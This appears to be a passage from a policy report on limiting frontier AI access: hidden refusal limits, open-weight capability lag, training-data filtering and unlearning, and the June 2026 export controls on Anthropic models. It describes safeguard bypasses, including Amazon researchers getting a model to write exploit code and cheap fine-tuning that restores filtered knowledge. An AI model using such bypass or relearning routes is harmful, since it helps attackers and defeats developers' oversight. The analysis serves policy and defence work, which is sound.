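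thezvi points out that every AI company already inhibits some answers through training, in ways users can't see. Those inhibitions can mislead people too, but they belong to the model that everyone tests. A limit that switches on for certain requests puts two different models behind one name, and the evaluator doesn't know which of them she has measured.

### Suspicion

People outside the affected 0.03% could not tell that they were unaffected. thezvi, who accepts most of Fable's other restrictions, considers this the decisive objection. He compares a hidden limit that affects 0.03% of requests but leaves people worried about 3% with a visible one that triggers ten times as often, on 0.3%. Out of a million requests, the visible limit would downgrade 3,000, while the hidden one would weaken 300 and cast doubt on 30,000. His percentages are guesses, but he did find suspicion on social media,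 where many of the replies he read confidently claimed that the true rate must be much higher than Anthropic's estimate.

Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis complaining that Fable's filters were already catching the firm's work on running models efficiently. The cause may have been the hidden limit, another classifier or an ordinary model failure. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would turn "a bit dumb" when someone worked on AI for Alzheimer's disease. The limit's published scope makes this unlikely, but an Alzheimer's researcher couldn't check while the limit was hidden.

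Anthropic had said it expected little effect on anything except frontier development. The repeated reasoning failures that its early prototypes caused in Mythos 5 give some reason to doubt this. The company monitored the released version for signs of distress in the model and found no increase, but it did not thereby test whether neighbouring research suffered.

### Restraining rivals

Other critics raised objections that would apply even if the limit were openly announced. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic lets itself use the leading model for frontier research while sabotaging others who try. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Will Brown, research lead at the startup Prime Intellect, took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.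 Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

Anthropic does use the model in this way, and says in the system card that AI assistance meaningfully accelerates its work, though by much less than a factor of two. thezvi thinks a company may reasonably refuse to help competitors with its own product, but he criticises Anthropic for presenting the limit purely as a safety measure. He also sees a tension between Anthropic's judgments that the model is well below its threshold for dangerous AI research and that it is still too useful to share for that purpose. These judgments are compatible, since a model can help researchers a lot without being able to replace them, but they suggest that Anthropic applies a stricter standard to its rivals' use than to its own.

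Howard proposed the reverse rule, which would bar only the laboratory with the best model from using it for frontier research. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This doesn't follow, because a competitor could use the model to catch up with that laboratory and then overtake it.

Anthropic has since accepted some restraint on itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to the-geek.ru's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, Anthropic will also bar itself from using a new frontier model to develop more powerful ones for the first 14 days after training. Safety research is exempt. This partly meets Howard's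 complaint, but Anthropic restricts itself for only two weeks and outsiders indefinitely.

### What a developer can disclose

A developer can disclose a limit in several ways, and some help evaders much more than others.

| Disclosure | What the user learns | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The limit affected this request | High: an evader gets a clear result from every attempt |
| Reason code | Which classifier was responsible | Some: an evader knows which safeguard to work on |
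| Name of the answering model | Whose answer this is | As high as a notice, since a change of name reveals the block |
| Published error rates | How often the classifier is wrong | Low: an average doesn't show how any one request will fare |

An evaluator most needs to know which model answered, and a notice of the switch alone can mislead her. After a fallback, Anthropic's API may send the rest of the conversation to the substitute model for about an hour. Those later responses have no marker of a switch, because no model refused on those turns, but each one still includes the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic follows a similar rule in its own reports. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in each section which of the two models Anthropic tested.

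A reason code helps an honest user decide whether to rephrase, appeal or choose another model. But it may not show her what to change, because the classifiers also process files, search results and stored memory, and text she didn't type can trigger them. Some refusals don't include a category.

Anthropic charges for requests it refuses under the AI-development, biology and distillation categories, even if the user receives no output. The charge is meant to make probing more expensive. It could discourage large automated attacks, but it is trivial for a well-funded laboratory, and researchers whom the classifier blocks by mistake also pay it.

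Error rates are the easiest of the four to disclose, and Anthropic has published the least about them. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of how often the limit would intervene, not how often it would do so wrongly, and the revised passage in the card omits that figure. A more useful figure would be the share of blocked AI-development requests that turned out to be harmless, with a separate figure for academic users.

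A developer that considers immediate notice too risky could delay it, such as by sending each customer a weekly list of the answers it had weakened. Someone trying to evade the restriction would have to wait days to learn whether each attempt had worked, while an evaluator could still discard the affected results before publishing. But a programmer who needed code the same afternoon would still get bad code without a warning.

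## What if the capability is available without the interface?

Restricting an interface prevents harm only if the people it stops can't get the same help elsewhere, and the most obvious alternative is an open-weight model.

### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

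To measure an open model's lag, AISI looked for the closed model with about the same score and counted the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require over ten years of security experience. It also tested them on attacks against simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack it had used to test GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. That attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

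| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on the short tasks | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the long attack falls outside the headline range. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking, so DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

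These tests covered only cybersecurity, and AISI warns that nobody can infer the gap in other subjects from them. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but the estimate doesn't show how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest advances AISI had ever recorded. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

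A first answer came later in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. The scores below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the American average on ExploitBench, which is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits.

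| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten that spring, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. Even so, a small and badly protected company now faces an attacker who needs no developer's permission to use the model. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate from the results how many months Kimi K3 is behind the leading models.

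The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, which is the right way to compare abilities. An intruder, however, has to choose between Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and a stronger public model that refuses. Restricting the stronger model prevents the harm that an intruder could do with its unrestricted version but not with Kimi K3. The gap in ability between the two was wide for difficult exploits in July and much narrower for simple attacks.

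### Moving to a model nobody can restrict

Honest researchers have the same choice, and some security professionals have turned to open-weight models after closed ones refused their requests. One practitioner found GLM-5.2 better at security research than Opus 4.6, although it got worse quickly in long conversations. Individual accounts don't show how many researchers have switched.

Besides avoiding refusals, a tester who runs the model on her own machines sends no client data to a developer, so the data-retention rules of trusted-access programmes don't affect her. Nobody can change the model halfway through a project or withdraw it. The model may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

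When a blocked researcher switches to an open-weight model, the developer and the people who monitor for misuse can no longer see her work. A restriction that sends many users to such models may therefore leave the developer knowing less about attackers than before.

### Two studies of beginners

In biology, the more basic question is whether models help untrained people at all. Two studies published in February 2026 reached very different conclusions.

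In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The study's five tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

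Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

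The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none, but make a very large one unlikely. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish the central tasks, but hardly anyone did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners at a computer instead. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models. The researchers report that, across eight sets of tasks, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy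 rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI models scored 27.7%, beginners without them scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the beginners look better by comparison. On several tests, the models scored higher alone than when beginners used them. The developers' safeguards apparently did little to stop the participants with models, since 89.6% of them gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

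The two results are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful source, probably because they could watch somebody at work. The models also made mistakes that a beginner couldn't catch, such as suggesting the wrong DNA sequences. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit on one long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. They suspect models help most with finding such a paper, but flaws in how they ran the task weaken the evidence.

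Both studies tested models from mid-2025, so neither can settle how dangerous a 2026 model would be when used by a beginner. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving. Neither study compared a restricted model with an unrestricted one, which a developer would need to do to know how much harm its classifiers prevent.

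The trials may be a better guide to what people can get without an interface. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states that open-weight models tend to lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If this holds for biology, anyone can now download a model about as useful as the ones the beginners in the trials had.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer who publishes weights can't rely on a classifier, but can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data. A program searched each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. In one version of the filter, documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which judged what they were about. The stricter version deleted them outright, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

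They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless biology. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in subjects outside biology. The filtered models also withstood further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models protected by other methods withstood.

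Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one such attempt at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, since the test questions and accompanying documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool.

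The omission affects every user. The questions in the test cover viral vectors, which gene therapists use, and the reconstruction of viruses from genetic sequences, which vaccine researchers use. A model that can't answer them is of little help to either group. The filter also removes unrelated documents, which make up 56 of every 100 it takes out, based on the 44% precision reported in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

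Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by removing individual tokens. If a physicist's biography contains a paragraph about her cancer treatment, a document filter must keep or delete the whole book, while a token filter can delete just that paragraph. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical ability while keeping ability in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more of the biology than document filtering did.

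Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In the largest, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability to what an unfiltered model would reach with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable decline on other subjects. This shows that the method works, but it would also make the model much less useful to a doctor who needed help with medicine.

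A model can still regain lost knowledge quickly. In *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model that was also trained against medical knowledge from the start needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many but still only 0.01% of its original training. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much better-looking ones in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on exam questions. Predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than the facts needed to answer those questions.

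### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, which takes far less compute than training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with an unlearning method in which the developer trains the model further to change its internal activations on dangerous text while preserving them on harmless text.

At first, unlearning worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But the knowledge soon came back, even when the researchers trained the model on harmless text about other subjects. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, probably because unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. Unlearning therefore mainly hinders people who use the model as published, including virologists who comply with its licence.

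Unlearning, unlike filtering, made models worse at using dangerous passages supplied to them, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two. Even the combination failed against the strongest attack they tested.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The best-known omission of training data in biology is in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

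Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used Evo 2 to rank mutations in human viruses by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory results. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Evo 2 scored 0.034. After about 29 hours of further training on one processor, it scored 0.164, close to the score of a model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. Training on a species' close relatives also restored the model's knowledge of that species within an hour, but this knowledge hardly transferred to more distant species.

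Wei and colleagues conclude that such filtering may not be very effective. They also found that Evo 2's internal activations already held useful information about viruses it had not been trained on. However, 0.164 is a low score, and the unfiltered model also scored low. The experiment shows that someone can cheaply undo the filtering, but the ability they regain is weak.

The harm to virology is easier to see. A botanist who studies a tomato virus lost the use of Evo 2 for that work, even though the virus doesn't threaten humans. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes technical and biosafety obstacles to using Evo and similar models in virology, and presents LucaVirus, a model built specifically for viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* presents another viral model, which its developers judged to pose little danger, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses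 in its training data infect humans. Other developers are free to include what one leaves out, and researchers who need the missing ability have a good reason to rebuild it.

Removing only some viral proteins from the training data might keep a model useful to a botanist who studies plant viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained without any viral proteins with models trained without only the proteins from viruses that infect humans.

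### Limiting the interface or limiting the model

The web server for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. Because this restriction is in the server rather than the model, the operator could lift it for a vaccine laboratory without retraining the model.

| | Limit on the interface | Knowledge filtered out | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
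| Can a vetted user regain the ability? | Yes | Only if the developer trains a second model | Yes, if the developer keeps the original |
| How does the developer correct a mistake? | Change a setting or retrain a classifier | Train the model again | Repeat the unlearning from the original |
| Does it still work once the weights are public? | No | Partly | Barely |

A developer can change an interface limit in a day if the change only involves adjusting a threshold or approving a user. Larger corrections take longer. Anthropic needed about two months to replace Fable 5's first biology filter, but that is still far quicker than retraining a leading model. For a closed model, an interface limit therefore hinders research less and is easier to correct than filtering the training data. Filtering the data makes more sense when the developer intends to publish the model's weights or fears that someone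 will steal them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could partly make up for omitted training data by connecting the model to a database of sensitive documents for trusted users only, since a filtered model can still use information it is given. This would help someone who needs a fact or a protocol, but it would be less useful to someone who needs the ability Evo 2 lost, which is recognizing patterns across a great many viral sequences.

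### Knowledge that can be switched on

Several groups are trying to build models in which sensitive knowledge sits in separate parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. With *x* as the input to a layer, the result is:

core(*x*) + *a* × virology(*x*) + *b* × cybersecurity(*x*) + …

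Each of *a*, *b* and so on is 1 if the user may access that subject and 0 if not. This works only if the knowledge ends up in the right module. Training on text about viruses always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core. Training on general text always updates the core.

The researchers trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, so one round of training gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each. The modular model scored about the same as separately filtered models on the subjects left on and those switched off. It also resisted further training about as well as they did, although that test used only about 500,000 tokens.

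To score the models, Roland and colleagues ask what fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, the score was 0.99 for a topic that was switched on and 0.61 for one that was switched off. The lower score doesn't indicate much remaining knowledge, because a model that never saw the topic scored 0.65 just by predicting the ordinary English that makes up much of any story. The gap between known and missing subjects widened as models grew, up to the largest they trained, which had 5 billion parameters.

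The modules did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, scoring 0.60 on the missing subjects against 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). The module that already specialises in viruses seems to learn most of the unlabelled text about them, while a filter lets that text through to the whole model. This matters in practice because real training data is never perfectly labelled.

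A company could use such a model to serve vetted virologists and the public from one system, and delete the virology module before publishing the weights. Nobody has shown that this works in a leading model, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some knowledge may not be separable, because virologists and immunologists know many of the same things. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explores a less demanding version for models that already exist. The method moves hazardous knowledge into designated components and lets the copy in the rest of the model decay. The developer can then remove those components.

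### What a few months are worth

Even a restriction that others will make obsolete gives defenders a head start, which AISI calls a preparation time.

The value of the lead depends on how fast defenders install repairs. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run a program with a serious flaw. If 200 of them install the repair each month, a four-month lead leaves 200 exposed and a seven-month lead leaves none. If only 20 install it each month, 920 are exposed after four months and 860 after seven. The extra three months protect 200 hospitals in the first case and 60 in the second.

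Patching so far looks more like the slow case. Maintainers took roughly six months to produce about 9,300 patches for flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found. At that rate, patching the 33,000 flaws rated critical or high would take about 21 months if each needed its own patch. The actual time is probably shorter, but it would have to be two-thirds shorter to fit within seven months. More maintainers would help at least as much as a longer delay.

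Some defenders can't use the time before open-weight models catch up with a restricted one. A small water company without access to the restricted model learns nothing during those months, and the owner of a device whose maker has stopped issuing updates can't install a fix however long the lead lasts. Once an open-weight model can do a task as well as the restricted one, blocking that task gives defenders no more time, so the developer should lift the block.

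Biology needs more lead time because its defences take longer to build. A few months may be enough to test a new model and update the screening of DNA orders, but not to develop a vaccine and put it through trials. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that governments should plan for the period in which a developer still holds a model back, and that evaluators should use it to consider what the model could do if someone added the biological data its developers left out. No one knows how long that period will last. AISI's figure of four to seven months comes entirely from hacking tests, so health agencies can't use it to predict how long they will have.

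## Who decides what is restricted, and for whom?

Anthropic alone decided what Fable 5 would refuse to do, but from 12 to 30 June 2026 a US government order kept everyone from using the model. That month the government also chose the first customers of OpenAI's newest model, although the President had just signed an order describing government review as voluntary.

### The executive order of 2 June

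The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers and officials would then choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

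The 30 days in the order come before release to the other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports often described the period instead as a review before public release. This section of the order also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

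On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

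Lutnick's letter is the best source on the government's reasons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He gave no details of the evidence for this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

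In July a congresswoman on a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if the evaluation concerned what the model could do in the wrong hands rather than how well its safeguards worked.

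Other officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to the President, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the bypass minor and refused to fix it (Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). An unnamed official told Politico, in a passage quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But a source close to Anthropic said that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A week later, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026), which is hard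 to reconcile with his officials' account.

The fear of foreign military users, unlike a bypass of Fable's safeguards, explains why the order was based on nationality. American criminals could also have used the bypass, but the order did not apply to them.

### Did the bypass matter?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from other models.

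Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others supported it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

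Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The officials published no evidence, and Amazon declined to discuss its advice to governments. Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't rule out that the same technique would have worked on harder ones.

### How the models came back

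On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were.

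Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on future releases, among other things. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

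By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique. The classifier wrongly flagged ordinary coding more often, so the fix inconvenienced programmers even though Anthropic's evidence indicated that the gap had been harmless.

The government's legal authority remains doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal basis at least plausible but notes that barring foreign employees could exclude the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

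### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but released it to only about 20 customers. The government had asked for this limit and approved the customers one by one, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI complied, but its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners who need them. The company called the preview a short-term step towards a repeatable process. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the public got access on 9 July.

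A 13-day delay does little harm to most researchers. They have more reason to worry that nobody published the criteria for the list. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who gets the newest model, with no law or oversight.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary route. Lutnick wrote in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). So in practice, the government was already doing something close to the licensing that the June order disclaims.

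Officials finished the AI review framework in August but didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details, and The Next Web reported that both the tests and the threshold are classified. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition from the left and right asked officials to publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Licensing System*, still couldn't determine which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

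Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, since knowing how long officials may take or how to appeal wouldn't help a developer game a test.

### A scale for judging a bypass

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a bypass on four criteria.

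| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, do as much | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

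The sum of the scores sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0.

Suppose a student publishes a bypass that makes a model list the flaws in old web software. The bypass works on the first try and on many programs, so it scores high on breadth, ease and discoverability. But a free scanner finds the same flaws, so the capability gain is zero and the bypass is rated CJS-0. The developer can block it in the next routine update and has no reason to withdraw the model.

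If no other tool could find those flaws and experts could use them in serious attacks, the capability gain would rise to 4, the maximum, and the bypass would rank at or near the top of the scale. Anthropic says it will start countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

The level can also fall over time. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a security flaw disclosed in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had revealed the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would score zero.

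Amazon's finding would have been rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. Officials who believed that it unlocked the model's full abilities would have rated it near the top. With the scale, the two sides could at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested by giving the same task to weaker models. But the draft doesn't name anyone to settle such a disagreement, and a developer that scores its own bypasses has a reason to choose a comparison that favors it. The scale also doesn't cover the fear in Lutnick's letter, which was about who might obtain the model.

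Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible bypasses of Fable 5. In late November its page still described the scale as an early draft.

### Protecting researchers who find faults

Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so Amazon's researchers could report a bypass without fear of losing their account. An independent researcher who does the same work may break the developer's terms of service, and the monitoring that catches attackers may get her account suspended.

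In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbour to people who test models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, and that anyone suspended should have a transparent way to appeal.

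A safe harbour needs to protect a researcher from both lawsuits and the loss of her account, because without the account she can't repeat her experiment. However, it only protects her from punishment. If a classifier blocks her virology questions, the safe harbour doesn't entitle her to answers, and she still needs a vetting programme to get them.

Companies have since moved some way towards the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that companies can adopt, to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not take legal action over it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

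The safety chapter covers the most capable models. Before releasing one, a signatory must get qualified outside evaluators to test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched and found no suitable evaluators. After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's embedded assessors had to negotiate for this kind of access.

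Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

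This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only for people a company accepts as evaluators. The company publishes the criteria and judges the applications. A student who finds a bypass on her own gets no protection from this part of the code. The limit on delay is also generous to companies, since 30 business days is six weeks, about half the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Three kinds of decider

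Companies, governments and independent bodies each have weaknesses as judges of who should have access.

| | Company | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sees the model, its safeguards and its users' requests | Knows more about foreign threats, but relies on companies for access | Knows what others agree to show it |
| Speed | Can switch off a model in hours and retrain a classifier in weeks | Stopped Fable 5 in a day and took 18 days to lift the order | Usually weeks or months |
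| Conflict of interest | Sells access and competes with some applicants | May favour or punish particular companies | Fewer, though it may depend on companies for access |
| Foreign researchers | Often eligible, sometimes later than Americans | Shut out by the June order | Could judge them by the same rules |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Mostly confined to lower tiers | No published route | Could judge their work, if its rules allow |
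| Poorly funded researchers | Some receive credits | Help is aimed at small hospitals, banks and utilities | Free access under the EU code, once accepted |

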